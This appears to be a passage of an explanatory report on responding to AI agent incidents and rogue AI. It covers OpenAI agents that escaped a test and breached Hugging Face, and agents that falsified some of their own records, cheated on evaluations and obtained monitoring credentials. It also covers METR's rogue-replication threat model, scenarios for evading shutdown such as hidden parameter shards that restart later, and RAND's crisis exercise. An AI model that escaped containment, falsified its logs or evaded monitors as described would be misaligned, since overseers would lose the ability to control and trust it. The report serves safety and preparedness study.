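The lockout protected Hugging Face but did not stop OpenAI's agents. On the morning of 13 July, they had also stolen a signing key from OpenAI's package server and could use it to forge administrator passes. Nobody noticed, and six days later agents running on a third model found the key material where the earlier agents had left it and regained administrator access.

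An alarm sounded at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. By 15:59 they had taken control of the machine hosting their sandbox by exploiting a publicly known Linux flaw. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. The alarm came early enough that most of that day's damage could have been prevented, but the damage continued while people investigated.

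OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It did not learn that the attacker was its own AI until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this exchange. Hugging Face could lock the attacker out without knowing whose it was, but only OpenAI could switch it off.

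Stopping the model everywhere took longer still. OpenAI's teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version, a little-used one that the first search had missed. OpenAI needed ten days from the alarm to find every version it has reported, even though it had full control of its own computers.

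The evidence for the second half of this story comes mostly from OpenAI. METR's researchers spent six days on the company's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work, some missing the end. Their brief ended on 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI set these limits. CrowdStrike, a security company advising OpenAI, checked key findings, and Hugging Face's records support the account of what happened on Hugging Face's side.

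### Breaches that went unnoticed for longer

Other cases took much longer to detect. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic discovered the breaches months after the first one.

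In June, OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government in September. Detection took between one and three months, depending on the exact dates. The Australian authorities then went between a day and two months more without information they needed to check their own systems. A victim that learns of a break-in from the attacker's owner can't shorten either delay.

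In these breaches, as in the one at Hugging Face, the AI companies had records of what their agents had done, which investigators of ordinary attacks almost never have. The evidence was available almost from the start, but nobody recognised what it meant. Reading such records automatically could greatly shorten these delays, provided that the agent runs on a computer whose owner keeps records.

### Attacks that people directed

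Criminals who use AI agents pose a different problem from agents that exceed their instructions, because the criminals want the harm and can try again after a failure. Their attacks show how fast agents can work against victims who have no access to the attacker's machines, but provide little evidence about whether an AI system would resist its owners.

In a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, the attackers went from an empty workspace to their first victim in under four hours. They reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. An organisation that planned to install a patch within a day would have been too late if it was among the first targets. Later targets could have benefited from a warning if earlier victims had noticed and reported the attack.

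The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers warn organisations about flaws in their systems, was itself attacked in September. It reportedly detected the attack in 19 minutes, began to respond 19 hours later and contained it after another nine hours. Containment therefore took more than 28 hours in total. If someone had responded immediately and still needed nine hours, it would have taken less than ten. Faster detection could have saved at most 19 minutes, so the institute would have benefited far more from an arrangement for waking someone up.

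### A database deleted in seconds

An AI agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's database and its backups in seconds. The incident involved neither an intruder nor a test that went wrong. The agent had the access it needed, so this was more like the CrowdStrike outage than a break-in.

No person can respond fast enough to interrupt a deletion that takes seconds. The damage depends on whether the agent is allowed to delete anything without a person's approval and, as at the freight company, whether there is a backup the agent cannot reach. With delayed deletion, where a provider keeps erased data for some days, recovering from such an accident would be routine.

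### The cases side by side

The table uses the five clocks from the freight company's case. The Hugging Face incident has two rows because the victim and the owner of the agents responded separately. A dash means no firm time is available.

| Case | Spread | Detection | Containment | Patch installation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, at the victim | 2.4 days | Up to 2.4 days | On 13 July, apparently the day of detection | Flaws closed by 16 July | Affected machines rebuilt by 16 July |
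| Hugging Face, at OpenAI | 11.7 days from internet access to the first stopped tests | 8.3 days from the break-in to the alarm | 5.6 hours to the first stopped tests, 10 days to the last model version | – | Rebuilding began by 20 July; end not reported |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations since April | Months | – | – | – |
| Medicare portal | – | One to three months | – | – | – |
| PaperCut campaign | First victim in under 4 hours, 395 in all | – | – | – | – |
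| Dutch institute | – | 19 minutes | 28 hours | – | – |
| PocketOS | Seconds | – | Too late to matter | – | – |

For Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal, only the time to detection is known, and it was at least a month. At OpenAI, detection took 8.3 days, counted in the table from the break-in at Hugging Face, and finding and shutting down the last version of the model took another ten. Counted from 26 May, when a team first saw agents reaching the internet, detection took nearly eight weeks. The Dutch institute's longest delay was between detecting the attack and acting on it. PocketOS had no useful time to respond.

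The incidents provide little data on patch installation. Hugging Face fixed its flaws within days, but it maintained the affected code itself, so it did not have to wait for a supplier to release a patch or for thousands of customers to install one. Such waits, which dominated the figures for ordinary software and made PHP2Shell so troublesome, played little part in its recovery. At OpenAI, agents exploited one publicly known flaw on 19 July, but they had already been inside the company's package server for days.

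### Automatic shutdown and the evidence for it

In its report of 26 August, OpenAI says it has restricted network access from its research computers and is moving risky tests into stronger sandboxes. It has also extended its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to training and tests of its most capable models.

The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was still working on a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and on a tool to stop all tests of a given kind across the company.

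Reversing the burden of proof is probably the most valuable of these changes. On 27 June, responders traced an alarm to the right test but let the test continue. A rule requiring them to pause the test unless they could show it was harmless might have helped, but a quicker alarm would not have. If staff had met both time limits on 19 July, they would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets and four and a half hours before the tests began to stop.

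OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it checked. The report gives no rate of false alarms, which matters because staff who receive too many will stop taking alerts seriously. In experiments it calls preliminary, OpenAI also found that a second model, used in its products to review risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

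Two findings suggest how the monitoring could fail. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsification was small in scale. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed had altered the logs its monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the records METR read. Agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool on 19 July. OpenAI does not report that they used the credentials against the tool, but agents that can log in to a shutdown system might be able to disable it.

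The unexplained event of 12 July is the best evidence that a shutdown would have worked. The agents whose processes ended stopped attacking, and METR's account mentions no attempt by them to carry on from elsewhere. Deliberately stopping every test would probably have ended the attack that night. It would also have done little harm, since stopping a test wastes computing time but doesn't interrupt essential services such as hospitals. Under Gruetzemacher's rule that the threshold for a measure should match the harm it does, AI companies should be willing to stop their own tests on weak evidence.

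The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved. These measures would let outsiders establish whether a company's account of its own response is accurate, which they could not do in July, but would not speed up the response.

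### How reassuring the record is

Much of the evidence from these incidents supports the resilience view. Hugging Face ended the intrusion in less than three days, without knowing who the attacker was and without help from the attacker's owner. Mandiant's median time from intrusion to discovery is 14 days. Hugging Face found the attack largely with the help of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have hoped. No one is known to have died in any of these cases, and no one had to shut down a region's networks. The ordinary measures of cancelling passwords, rebuilding machines and ending processes were enough.

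The agents' speed was also less decisive than it might seem, because their thousands of attempts over several days left a long trail. An attacker that tries something every 22 seconds gives a good monitoring system many chances to notice it. Better-protected companies may well find such attackers faster than they would find a patient human spy.

But as with most of the worms, the damage was limited partly because of the agents' goal, which was to pass a test. If their goal had been to wipe data, they would have had more than a day of administrator-level access in which to do it. The comparison with Mandiant's median also makes the response look better than it should, because we don't know how many similar intrusions remain undiscovered. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made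 up results. Few of those involved a break-in, and the list necessarily leaves out undetected incidents.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's experience on 8 July supports this warning, since blocking one route kept the agents off the internet for only about three hours of working time. But it is weaker evidence about the future than it appears, because OpenAI could have kept the test switched off. Instead, it repaired one flaw and restarted the test, which gave hundreds of agents a strong reason to find another.

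A post on Schneier's website asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. For incident response, the difference is that Morris could not recall his program once it was running on thousands of other people's machines, whereas OpenAI could cut off every agent once it knew what was happening, because the models directing them ran on its own hardware. The agents used outside computers as bases, but OpenAI's report describes no attempt to copy a model elsewhere.

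Responders in the 2026 cases never faced a system known to be trying to survive. Such a system would have reason to copy itself onto other people's machines, avoid attention until it had done so, and spread the copies among owners who don't log its activity. OpenAI took ten days to track down the versions of a model even though they were on its own computers and were not hiding.

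## Arguments about a rogue AI that resists removal

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. A rogue AI would be much harder to remove if it had copies on other people's machines, money to rent more machines and a reason to avoid shutdown. Patching would do little to stop such a system, and researchers disagree about whether other measures would be enough.

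### What a patch leaves in place

A patch closes one way into a machine, which can end an outbreak if the attacker has no other way in. But suppose the agent in the freight company's case had stolen $40,000, rented ten servers from six hosting companies under false names, and put a copy of itself on each. The gateway patch would still have protected the freight company, but it would have had no effect on the ten servers, because the agent rented them and didn't need a flaw to get in.

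Taking away what such a system holds requires different actions by different people.

| What the AI holds | How to take it away | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on hijacked machines | Isolate and rebuild each machine | The owner of each machine |
| Copies on rented machines | Close the account and stop the machine | The hosting company, once it knows which customer is the AI |
| Money | Freeze or seize it | Banks, exchanges and courts |
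| Stolen passwords | Cancel and replace them | Every organisation that issued one |
| Stored files of its parameters | Find and delete them | The owner of the storage |

Partly removing a rogue AI may not stop it for long. An AI that loses its servers but keeps its money can rent new servers, and it needs only one stored file to restart.

Finding every copy is also harder than finding most of them. If responders have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding all ten copies but only a 37 per cent chance of finding all 100. With 1,000 copies, they will almost certainly miss at least one. If one copy survives and the number doubles every week, there will be 100 copies again in less than seven weeks.

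The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. Copies of the same system are likely to behave similarly, such as by installing the same software or contacting the same addresses, so responders who capture one copy can use it to find the rest. Machines infected with Conficker all checked for instructions at addresses that defenders could predict, which let the defenders cut off its operators. An AI that knew this would have reason to make its copies behave differently, but this would make them harder to coordinate.

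### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources they need" to operate independently of people. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes described the danger for METR in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). For a system that starts inside an AI company, it amounts to a chain of five steps:

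1. **Escape.** The system gets its parameters out of the company, or a thief does it. An open-weight model can skip this step.
2. **Income.** It earns or steals money.
3. **Computing power.** It rents, buys or hijacks machines that can run it.
4. **Evasion of shutdown.** It keeps enough copies running while companies and police look for them.
5. **Harm.** It uses what it has gained to do damage that a single short-lived agent could not.

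If each of the five steps had an even chance of success, all five would succeed only 3 per cent of the time. But a system with several copies can retry a failed step, and it can use hijacked machines in place of income. A system that has only just escaped may already be able to delete a database, so stopping it at a late step limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

Responders have the greatest advantage during the escape, because one company controls the machines and keeps the records. After that, they depend on hosting companies, banks and machine owners in many countries, most of whom don't know they are involved.

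METR has since assessed several times whether AI systems could complete such a chain. In November 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. A deliberately aggressive projection gave OpenAI's models at most about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, and other reasonable projections stayed below 20 hours. METR considered even a time horizon of that length too short for rogue replication, because a system hiding from police and fraud investigators would need to carry out complex operations very reliably. Existing agents could solve hour-long programming problems but still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

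According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or protect one from a determined shutdown. The judgement covered six months and assumed that progress stayed on trend. It applies mainly to the period before an AI escapes.

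In June, METR (2026) still thought that limited ability, more than good intentions, kept current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. But its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was almost unusable because the model cheated so often. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Whether the model exceeded a 20-hour ceiling like the one in November therefore depends on how one counts cheating. METR called none of these figures robust and relied on other tests and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR's overall judgement had changed little in seven months, but the evidence for it had become less precise.

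### Rohlf's objections, two years later

The security engineer Chris Rohlf thinks fears of a rogue AI that resists removal usually ignore how computers work and what they cost to run. In *AI Replication* (2024), he called the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low in the short to medium term", citing hardware, cost and the chance of detection. Events since then have affected some of these objections more than others.

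**Hardware.** A language model needs powerful GPUs to run and far more of them to train, so unlike Slammer, it cannot run on just any computer. Rohlf noted, though, that a system could reduce its hardware needs by accepting less accuracy. For example, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter but about 14 at half a byte, which is small enough for some gaming GPUs.

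In 2026, models that run on a single GPU broke into test machines and installed working copies of themselves there. The need for a GPU still limits where copies can run, but it no longer confines a capable attacker to data centres. The objection that a rogue AI would lack computing power remains strong for training. A rogue AI that can't pay for training keeps roughly the abilities it escaped with, while defenders get better models every few months. It could download a newer open-weight model, but that would be a different system and might not share its aims.

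Rohlf conceded that a rogue AI could cover its running costs through legal work, such as programming or bug bounties. He doubted that this could also pay for training new models, which would probably require crime. He put the average ransom in 2024 at about $5 million.

How fast a rogue AI could replicate depends heavily on its source of income. Suppose a copy costs $50 a day to run, earns $60 a day, and needs $1,500, a month's rent in advance, to start another copy. Saving $10 a day, it would need 150 days. As in the epidemic model, the population shrinks if hosting companies shut down the average copy sooner than that. But a single $5 million ransom would pay for more than 3,000 copies for a month. Slow replication funded by honest work should therefore be fairly easy to suppress, while one successful crime could let the system grow faster than anyone could investigate its accounts.

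AI systems have done well at obtaining money and computing power in simulations, but real banks and hosting companies check identities, and real customers complain. No public evidence shows that an AI system has supported itself for months without human help, so this part of Rohlf's case is untested rather than refuted.

Another of Rohlf's arguments has weakened since he made it. He argued that an AI could study its own sandbox closely but not a distant company's systems, so finding flaws there would take a lot of resources. He added that no existing model could find and exploit flaws in real time, as a takeover would require. Since then, OpenAI's agents have gone from a sandbox into another company's production network. Much of the internet also runs on software that anyone can download and examine, and AI tools helped people find serious flaws in WordPress that way. Monitoring and settings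 that outsiders can't see still protect careful organisations, but a rogue AI looking for somewhere to run can choose careless ones.

**Detection.** Worms are conspicuous because they repeat the same actions, and defenders have become better at detecting and stopping them. Rohlf also expected crime to attract police and security researchers. Evidence from current agents mostly supports him. METR found them much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at writing software, and the Toronto worm made no attempt to hide.

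A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR reports that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models still have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so their plans usually appear in text that a monitor could read.

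Nobody can read that reasoning once the model runs on an unmonitored machine. Responders would have to look for outside signs, such as unusual traffic, heavy GPU use or payments from suspicious accounts. Rohlf's argument about detection is therefore weaker after escape, when replication would begin. It also depends on models remaining bad at hiding. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

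Rohlf also observed that societies control crime partly by threatening to arrest criminals. He expected that threat to have little effect on an AI system, which supports the other side's case.

### Accidents and adversaries

How to respond to an escaped system depends on whether it is working against the responders. Gruetzemacher separates cases where recovery is costly from those where it is impossible, and divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat anyone. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before people can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other ends the problem. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to each countermeasure.

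He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can easily reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. If a circuit breaker fails, the machines it protects should disconnect. For adversaries he recommends escalation, in which authorities take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit breakers are politically easy enough to install now, while escalation would need authority at the level of national security.

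Among adversarial cases, the right response also depends on how capable the system is and how far it has spread.

| | Not yet widespread | Widespread or deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of modest copies on cloud servers and consumer devices |
| More capable | A system that has just escaped and still depends on a few machines | A powerful system that has prepared for attempts to remove it |

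A fast response helps most against a capable system that has just escaped. In July, OpenAI began stopping its tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. If an escaped model and each of its copies had made a new copy every 54 minutes, the pace in Palisade's demonstration, there would have been about 70 copies by then. A real escape would probably spread more slowly than it did on Palisade's undefended machines. But OpenAI's search for the last version of its model took ten days, and a response that long might come too late even if an escaped model spread much more slowly.

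Accidents and adversaries are harder to tell apart during an attack than in theory. OpenAI's agents showed signs of both, since they were only trying to pass a test but sometimes falsified records. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and acknowledges that it doesn't explain how responders would distinguish the two. When they can't, the sensible first step within a single data centre is probably an automatic stop that is easy to reverse.

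### Why containment alone may not last

Gruetzemacher would contain a rogue AI by targeting five things it needs to operate at a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Cutting these off can stop the damage, but surviving copies of the AI can start again once the services return.

A rogue AI could prepare to restart after governments lift their emergency measures. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, a system splits its parameters into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects reports that governments are lifting the measures, it reassembles the pieces and restarts the system with a message written beforehand. The restarted system would be very slow, but it would have information about why its previous attempt failed.

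This plan is demanding because the AI would need access to many devices in advance, enough spare copies of each piece to survive lost and replaced phones, and a working network at the end. The small program might also be easier to find than the parameters. Responders could use the interruption to install patches, replace passwords and examine captured copies, so they would not necessarily have to start over. The danger is greatest when containment also stops the responders' work, for example because engineers can't exchange files while the network is off.

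Authorities could be almost certain of eradicating the AI if they kept the network disconnected until they had replaced the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. If there were no sign of the AI, people would grow impatient to have the network back, even though the AI might only be waiting. Authorities would have to decide how much evidence of its absence was enough while hospitals and food suppliers were still working without normal communications.

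### Three options for a worldwide emergency

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three responses to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and threatens human welfare or the survival of the US government. Vermeer chose measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly by itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise in which RAND gave participants this kind of decision.

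#### Specialised AI tools

Defenders could release software that spreads the way the rogue AI does. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. It would work like malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that its calculations would be useless. A "hunter/killer" AI would go further by finding and deleting the rogue AI's copies.

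Nobody has built either tool for this purpose. To defeat an adaptable opponent, the hunter/killer may need as much independence as the opponent has, but people also have to keep control of it, and the restrictions that keep it safe could make it lose. Vermeer thinks better access to computing power might compensate, since governments could give the hunter/killer whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines.

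Both tools would break into computers without their owners' consent. Digital vermin would also take processing power that those owners might need for their own emergency work. If the tools went out of control, they would create a second problem of the same kind. A kill switch would reduce that danger, but the rogue AI might find it and use it.

#### Shutting down the internet

Without the internet, copies of a rogue AI would find it hard to spread or coordinate. But the internet has no central off switch, and Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

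The first would interfere with the border gateway protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network operators withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably based outside the United States, and automatic systems that detect faulty routes might reverse the change.

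The US government might have more influence over the domain name system, the directory that translates names such as a company's web address into numeric addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, stored copies of the directory would keep many names working for about a day. An AI could keep its own list of numeric addresses and might be barely affected, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

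Engineers could also disconnect the more than 1,000 exchange points, the buildings where networks exchange traffic, and the over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. Private cables and satellites would carry some of the rest. Disconnecting everything quickly enough to be useful would be physically impossible.

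All three methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it, and they would have to organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt payments, factories, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces. A capable AI might find a way around the shutdown before a hospital did, so the measure could hurt the people responding more than the AI.

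#### A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the earth. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At the usual reference strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components.

The effect of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse on real buildings is very uncertain. Metal walls without windows reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The strongest part of a pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 nuclear explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Countries with nuclear weapons would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and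 might retaliate.

Electromagnetic pulses meant to disable an AI's computers could do more harm to power lines, which pick up much more energy because they are longer. People would lose electricity and communications, while an AI with shielded machines or a stored copy might recover. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for a worthwhile attack would be met.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is reliable, although he considers AI tools somewhat more promising. He suggests that governments might combine them, using AI tools first, a network shutdown to limit further spread, and nuclear explosions only as a last resort. His paper is strong evidence against counting on a quick, worldwide remedy, but it doesn't show that every response would fail, because he excluded local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and anything that requires agreement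 between countries. He thinks that agreements made before a crisis could make coordinated local action possible, and that such action would do less damage and have a better chance of working.

### Losses that allow no second attempt

Companies improved their defences by learning from earlier worms, but some people doubt that they could do the same with rogue AI, because the first serious failure might be final. Gruetzemacher attributes the shortage of work on incident response to an assumption that such incidents would be unmanageable, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as people who hold it.

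Three kinds of loss could have this finality, and they defeat incident response in different ways.

A released pathogen would keep spreading even after people had switched off the AI that designed it and recovered every computer. Vaccines and quarantine might limit deaths but could not reverse them. Gruetzemacher notes that stories of AI catastrophe often depend on engineered diseases or on atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building objects atom by atom.

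An AI system that seized lasting control of enough weapons, factories and communications could stop any attempt to remove it. People might survive. Gruetzemacher writes that the outcome could range from an oppressive society to one in which humans no longer mattered, but that it would last indefinitely. In Vermeer's most extreme scenario, the AI could affect both computer networks and the physical world, and could survive without people to maintain its equipment. If it still needed people for maintenance, they might regain control by refusing to work or by letting the machines break down.

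Cyberattacks have so far given states little of this sort of power. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that the main limit has been a shortage of highly skilled people, which AI is likely to relieve. If he is right, the modest results of past attacks are a poor guide to what an AI with thousands of expert-level copies could do. But more expertise would not give the AI factories or soldiers, so it would still need a way to turn access to computers into physical control.

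Gradual dependence, which Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", differs from both because there might be no attack. Over several years, companies and governments give AI systems more work, people lose the skills to do it themselves, and supervision becomes a formality. Eventually no group of people can agree to switch the systems off or manage without them. An alarm would have nothing to detect, because people would have approved each step. In a fully automated power grid, for instance, there might be nobody left who knows how to close the breakers by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015.

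The total danger from repeated attempts depends on what people learn between them. Suppose rogue systems make 50 attempts at an irreversible takeover, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. If people learn nothing, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39 per cent. If each failure teaches people enough to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total chance is only about 2 per cent, and most of it comes from the first two attempts. An optimist is therefore right that early, clumsy failures would make later catastrophes less likely.

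Pessimists can reply that a sufficiently capable AI would recognise a hopeless attempt and wait until it was likely to win. The first attempt people noticed might then have far more than a 1 per cent chance of success. But Gruetzemacher points out that an AI system may expect its developer to replace it soon and take a large risk while it still can. Competition between systems might produce early failures for the same reason. These failures would be useful warnings only if people recognised them and changed something, and OpenAI's handling of its alarms in June 2026 gives some reason to doubt that they would.

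### Blocking the physical steps

An AI cannot release a disease or run a country with software alone. It also needs materials, machines, electricity and usually people, and institutions can control access to all of these. The reply to the no-second-attempt argument is therefore that people should secure the physical steps an AI would have to take, even if their computers are compromised.

Gruetzemacher argues that safeguards can work against a more intelligent AI if they depend on physical and mathematical limits. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from a system under human control, with the check built into the hardware so that software could not remove it. Power stations could have manual shutdown switches that no network command can override, and could require two people to be present for a restart. Governments could monitor equipment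 for making organisms, and companies that sell custom-made DNA could refuse orders that match known pathogens. Such measures could make recovery possible, though still difficult, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

An AI facing these barriers would have to rely more on persuading, bribing or deceiving people, who are less predictable than software. If a plan needed ten people and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that no one would report it is about 11 per cent. The AI could reduce the risk of being reported by choosing its helpers carefully or by dividing the work so that no one understood its purpose. Even so, involving many people would give investigators opportunities that a plan carried out entirely by software would not.

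Resilience might also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system able to estimate its chances would be less likely to try if it expected people to cut off networks or power. The threat of a shutdown is believable only if the country could survive one, so he gives priority to emergency supplies of food and medicine. This argument doesn't conflict with Rohlf's doubts about deterrence, because it relies on the AI's chance of failure rather than on punishment. The threat would have no effect on an accidental loss of control or on a system that expected its developer to delete it anyway.

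*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent system from doing harm would also protect against a hostile state, a criminal or an AI company using an obedient one. They would work even against openly released models that no company could recall. Training an AI to have good aims does not protect against people who want to use AI to do harm.

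The barriers are difficult to build because they have to be complete. Gruetzemacher says that experts would need an exhaustive and continually updated list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage such a project. Many of the measures would also have to apply worldwide. One country that sold robots without the hardware check, or one laboratory that made any DNA sequence a customer ordered, could leave open a route that all the others had closed. A list of known pathogens would also miss a new one unlike any on it.

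Gradual dependence is the hardest case for this reply because the institutions meant to prevent it would themselves become dependent. A manual switch is little help if a government believes that using it would cause a famine. Regular practice at running essential services without AI could preserve the necessary skills, but organisations would have to keep paying for a slower method they rarely used.

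Pessimists who argue that recovery would be impossible must show that a rogue AI could get through the physical steps before people noticed and stopped it, or could persuade enough people to help. The survival of copies on forgotten computers does not establish this. Optimists must show that effective barriers will exist wherever they are needed before such a system appears, and that people will keep them in place even when removing them would save money. Showing that institutions could build such barriers in principle is not enough.

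## Crisis exercises and expert forecasts

Shutdown switches and offline backups help only if officials know when to use them. RAND rehearsed such decisions in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents attack computer networks around the world. RAND held four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

About 50 people took part, according to Smith and colleagues' counts for each session. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. The last session had only officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

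In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants had to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. Participants had to advise the president again.

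Participants' advice depended most on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The first and last responses conflict, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while running a joint network defence with it.

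Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Containment can therefore begin before attribution, as it did at Hugging Face. But attributing that attack took nine days, so the week the scenario allowed was not too pessimistic.

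Every group wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. Participants didn't know which machines were most at risk. They resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too general for deciding what to unplug first. Private companies own most of the machines, and many robots are imported, so a shutdown would need help from manufacturers abroad. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines in case an attacker took control of the software.

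All four groups also recommended large-scale coordination with companies, other governments and civil society. Only one noted that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network needed for this. Maersk's staff could use WhatsApp in 2017 because NotPetya had left it working, but officials in this scenario could not count on such a substitute.

In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise report, has separately judged such weapons very unlikely to be worthwhile. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots themselves, while others feared that people would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

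### What the exercise cannot measure

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread so far. This is only weak evidence that such an attack would be irreversible, because RAND had written the worldwide spread into the scenario. The agents would still have spread worldwide a week later, no matter how good the participants' advice was in the first half.

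The exercise also involved no real networks, so it could not show how long engineers would take to disconnect a data centre or restore a hospital's records. RAND chose participants for their experience and availability, and its analysts drew the findings from notes of the discussions. Four sessions can reveal gaps that experienced people notice within two hours, but they are too few to estimate how often a government would choose well.

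Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with changes, such as letting participants attribute the attack quickly or giving them better-protected infrastructure. Those sessions could show whether faster attribution leads to better decisions, if the groups are similar enough to compare.

### Forecasts of damage from AI-enabled worms

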